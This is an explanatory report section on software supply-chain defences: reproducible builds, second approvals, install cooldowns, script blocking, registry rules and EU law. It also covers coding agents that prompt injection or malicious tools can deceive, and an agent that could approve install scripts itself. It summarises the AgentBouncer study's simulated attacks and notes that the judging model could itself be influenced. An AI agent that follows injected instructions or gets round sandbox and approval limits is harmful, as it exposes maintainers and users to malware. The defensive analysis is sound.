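Checking that a package matches its source code is much easier in some package repositories than in others. Debian builds its packages on its own machines and records what went into them, while npm and PyPI accept finished packages that maintainers have built anywhere. Solarin and colleagues wrote a program that tries to rebuild packages using only public information, and used it to study 34,005 packages. Depending on the registry, 53 to 87 percent of the rebuilds that finished matched the published package, allowing for harmless differences such as timestamps. The share of all packages that outsiders can check is lower, because 15 to 42 percent had no valid link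 to their source code. Even with a link, the program often could not identify which version of the source the maintainer had used.

Practitioners disagree about whether reproducible builds are worth the effort. At the 2025 industry meeting that Lin and colleagues describe, some participants saw little value in getting the same output twice and preferred provenance.

Debian built XZ from the release archive that Jia Tan had prepared, so its builds did not expose the backdoor. Anyone repeating the build would have got the same backdoor. The useful check would have been to compare the archive with the public source and regenerate the extra files that such archives normally contain.

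### Approval by a second person

A project can require a second maintainer to approve every change, which participants at the same meeting recommended after XZ. This helps against both stolen accounts and dishonest insiders, although both reviewers may overlook the same thing. Jia Tan and Mythos 5 both had help from accounts that were probably or certainly fake, so a project should count approvals only from people it has already chosen. Many projects either have no second maintainer or don't require approval, as Reviewsaur's figures on unapproved merges show.

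Staged publishing, which npm introduced in May 2026, suits small projects better because it requires a second step instead of a second person. The pipeline uploads a new version, but users can't install it until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a security key. GitHub presents this as a way to stop malware that has taken over a pipeline from publishing by itself. Since September, maintainers have been able to approve a version only after npm finishes scanning it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Staging is optional, and it doesn't stop a malicious maintainer like Jia Tan, who could have approved his own release.

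### Waiting before installing

Most malicious releases of popular packages disappear within hours, so a user who installs only versions at least a few days old will usually avoid them. The 41 releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of one release is unknown.

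Those attacks all used stolen credentials, and attacks of that kind tend to be easy to notice. The XZ backdoor and event-stream's malicious dependency both went undetected for over a month, so waiting a week would not have stopped them.

Another risk is that if everyone waits to install new releases, some malware will be discovered later. The crash that exposed the LiteLLM attack happened only because someone had installed the bad release. Other discoveries wouldn't be delayed, because automatic scanners examine new releases whether or not anyone installs them.

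Few projects adopted a waiting period when it was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. In the ten months to April 2026, 135 of them (9 percent) had adopted a waiting period, usually of seven days. Nearly all the projects that explained their decision mentioned security, often because an automatic checker had warned them.

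Defaults have since changed. Dependabot now waits three days after a release unless a project chooses otherwise. pnpm has waited one day since April, though it will still install a newer release if no older one fits. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists similar options in many other tools, including those for Ruby and Elixir. npm has the option but leaves it off by default. InfoQ (2026) notes that many of GitHub's changes this year alter defaults instead of adding options, and Tanaka's figures suggest this is the right approach.

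Waiting is riskiest when the new version is an urgent fix. A three-day wait for the PHP2Shell fixes, for example, would have left websites vulnerable just as widespread attacks began. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply chain security for coding agents, makes the general point that out-of-date dependencies expose a project to flaws that attackers already know and use.

Dependabot therefore lets security updates skip its waiting period. Renovate, a rival tool, did the same until November 2026, when it began delaying security updates in pnpm projects too. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, explains that under the old behavior an attacker could have skipped the delay by publishing a malicious "fix" for a known flaw. Neither default is right for every update. The safest compromise is probably to wait by default and have a person approve an exception for one exact version, but someone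 must be available to do that quickly.

### Blocking install scripts

npm 12 skips any install script that the user has not approved, prints a warning and continues. It saves the user's approvals in the project's files, so a whole team can share them (GitHub, 2026). People using npm 11 get warnings at most.

npm v12 doesn't run install scripts by default, which removes a method attackers favour. Almost every worm and password stealer on npm since late 2025 ran during installation, according to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026). But packages that compile code or download a browser need their scripts. If nobody approves those scripts, the installation seems to succeed and the program fails later.

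Blocking scripts misses code that runs later, and it doesn't help if a package the user has already approved turns malicious. Gooding adds that npm shows the user which command a script will run but not what the command does. A coding agent that can run any command could also approve scripts itself, so a person should control changes to the approval list.

### Limiting what a coding agent can do

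The most useful limits on coding agents still hold after an attacker has deceived the model. The first is isolation, in which the agent runs in a container or virtual machine that holds none of the developer's passwords and can reach only the websites the agent needs. The second is to restrict the agent's permissions. Ambient Code's AI reviewer, for example, could not change files.

A third limit is to keep secrets away from any job that reads strangers' text. The temporary files that such a job shares with the release job also need protection, because attackers got in through them at TanStack and probably at Cline. Since June 2026, GitHub has restricted how less trusted jobs can alter these files. GitHub's standard step for downloading a project's code also now refuses strangers' code in the situations that attackers most often exploit.

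Human approval of each command is weaker than it sounds, because there are so many commands. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports Bloom Security's estimate that AI agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, or about 12 a day, not counting those packages' dependencies. Bloom has an incentive to estimate high because it sells protection against this risk, but most people wouldn't carefully check even a quarter of that number.

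A package can also become malicious after a person has approved the code that uses it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a harmless agent skill relied on a package without specifying an exact version. A malicious version published after the review would run the next time someone used the skill, even though the skill's own files had not changed. Specifying an exact version prevents this and takes almost no effort.

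### AgentBouncer

Fixed limits are often too tight or too loose, because an agent that updates dependencies needs internet access and one that corrects a spelling mistake does not. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tests a system that decides case by case. The system works on system calls, a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network.

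AgentBouncer holds each request until it has made a decision. It first checks for an earlier decision on the same request during this task, then checks its fixed rules and any broader permission it has granted. If none of these covers the request, it uses a language model to judge how necessary the request is for the task and how safe it is. The less necessary the request seems, the more confident the model must be that it is safe. If AgentBouncer refuses, the program gets an ordinary permission error and the agent can continue with the rest of its work.

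In one example, a tool for checking code changes did its job but also secretly deleted a system file. Defences that check only the agent's commands missed the deletion because the command looked normal. Another defence detected the deletion and stopped the program, but too late to save the file. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task.

Joos and Pradel ran 340 simulated attacks, combining 85 harmful goals with four methods: prompt injection, a malicious tool, a malicious script on the machine, and a corrupted project.

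| Measure | Unprotected agent | With AgentBouncer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 99.41% | 10.59% |
| Ordinary tasks solved, with no attack | 71.47% | 72.94% |
| Added time per ordinary task | None | 47 seconds |
| Added AI cost per ordinary task | None | $0.0036 |

AgentBouncer caused only 0.25 percent of harmless tool calls to fail, and the small difference in tasks solved is probably due to chance. One of the six other defences that Joos and Pradel tested stopped about as many attacks, but the agent solved hardly any tasks with it.

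Still, 36 of the 340 attacks succeeded, too many for a machine that holds release tokens, so AgentBouncer works best as an addition to isolation. It also relies on a language model that reads the task and the agent's stated reasons, and an attacker might influence both. It checks for direct harm to the machine, its user or outsiders, so it would probably not stop a deceived agent from writing a subtle flaw into datewren.

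### How the protections would have done in four attacks

The table generously assumes that everyone involved had already fully adopted each protection. The verdicts are inferences from published accounts of the attacks, which nobody has rerun with these protections in place. "Shai-Hulud" means the first version of the worm.

| Protection | XZ Utils | Shai-Hulud | Cline | AISI incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
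| Trusted publishing | Missed: Jia Tan was allowed to publish | Slowed: fewer tokens to steal, though later worms used pipelines | Stopped: the bad release used a leftover token | Missed: the malware was in a pull request |
| Reproducible builds | Slowed: comparing the release with its source could have exposed the trigger | Slowed: a check could have shown that packages did not match their source | Slowed: a check could have exposed the added script | Missed: the malware was in the proposed source |
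| Second approval of changes and releases | Slowed: a second reader might also have missed the disguised files | Stopped: a stolen token could not approve a release | Stopped: Cline's staff would not have approved it | Stopped, narrowly: the agent needed the maintainer's approval |
| Seven-day wait | Missed: discovery took 33 days | Stopped for those who waited: the releases studied lasted under a day | Stopped: the release lasted eight hours | Missed: waiting protects users, not the maintainer |
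| Install script blocking | Missed: the backdoor needed no such script | Slowed: the malware could run later instead | Stopped: the only change was an install script | Missed: the malware was in the project's own code |
| Isolation and narrow permissions for agents | Missed: no agent took part | Slowed: an isolated agent has fewer secrets to steal | Stopped: the agent could not have reached the release job | Stopped: the agent could not have contacted outsiders |

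No protection in the table would clearly have stopped the XZ attack, because the attacker was a legitimate maintainer. Jeff Williams, quoted by ReversingLabs, says npm's newer rules likewise "still can't address the problem of malicious insiders or compromised maintainers."

### New rules at the registries

After Shai-Hulud, GitHub announced stricter rules for publishing on npm, including tokens that expire after seven days. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reported 195 corrupted packages and over 500 malicious versions at the time. VentureBeat's later figure of more than 500 packages may therefore be a count of versions. Other registries have also tightened their rules.

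| Rule | Registry | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older "classic" release tokens no longer work | npm | In force since late 2025 |
| Important accounts cannot publish for 72 hours after a change of email address | npm | In force since June 2026 |
| Nobody can add files to a release more than 14 days old | PyPI | In force since July 2026 |
| Tokens that skip the second login factor cannot change account settings | npm | In force since about August 2026 |
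| The same tokens cannot publish directly | npm | Expected around January 2027 |

The dates come from GitHub, Gooding and Nesbitt, and from GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) for the first rule.

The 72-hour rule might have stopped the attack on axios because, according to Santos-Grueiro, the attacker had changed the account's email address. An attacker who knows the rule can leave the address unchanged, but the real owner then has a better chance of receiving npm's warnings. After two takeovers, the Arch User Repository, a collection of packages for Arch Linux, stopped letting people adopt abandoned packages. This prevents handovers like event-stream's, but also leaves abandoned packages with no one to fix them.

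### Who pays, and who is responsible?

These protections mostly benefit the companies that use open-source software, while registries and maintainers do much of the work. ReversingLabs reports that eight organisations, including the Python Software Foundation and the Rust Foundation, have warned that the situation is near breaking point and that major users need to commit support.

More ambitious protections would cost more. Enyedi proposes that AI agents build software only from modules that people have reviewed and certified. An agent would then have to trust far fewer strangers, but someone would have to pay people to review every new version.

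Governments can also make companies responsible for the software they sell. US officials told Hamer and colleagues in 2025 that vendors still resisted giving agencies a full list of a product's components, and that the agencies had no direct requirement they could use to force them.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is stricter. It became law in December 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of software and connected devices have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. From 11 December 2027, when the main duties apply, manufacturers will have to check the components they use, including free ones, and provide security updates throughout a product's support period. Manufacturers that find a flaw in an open-source component will have to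 tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written.

The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to software meant for commercial use. From December 2027 they must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities. They already have some reporting duties, but they don't face the Act's fines.

An unpaid individual like Lasse Collin is neither a manufacturer nor a steward, so the Act puts no duties on him. A company that sells a product containing XZ would be responsible for checking it. The company could pay for a second maintainer to do that, or it could run a scanner and send Collin the results. The Act doesn't require the company to pay him, and curl's experience suggests that more reports without more help would make his work harder.
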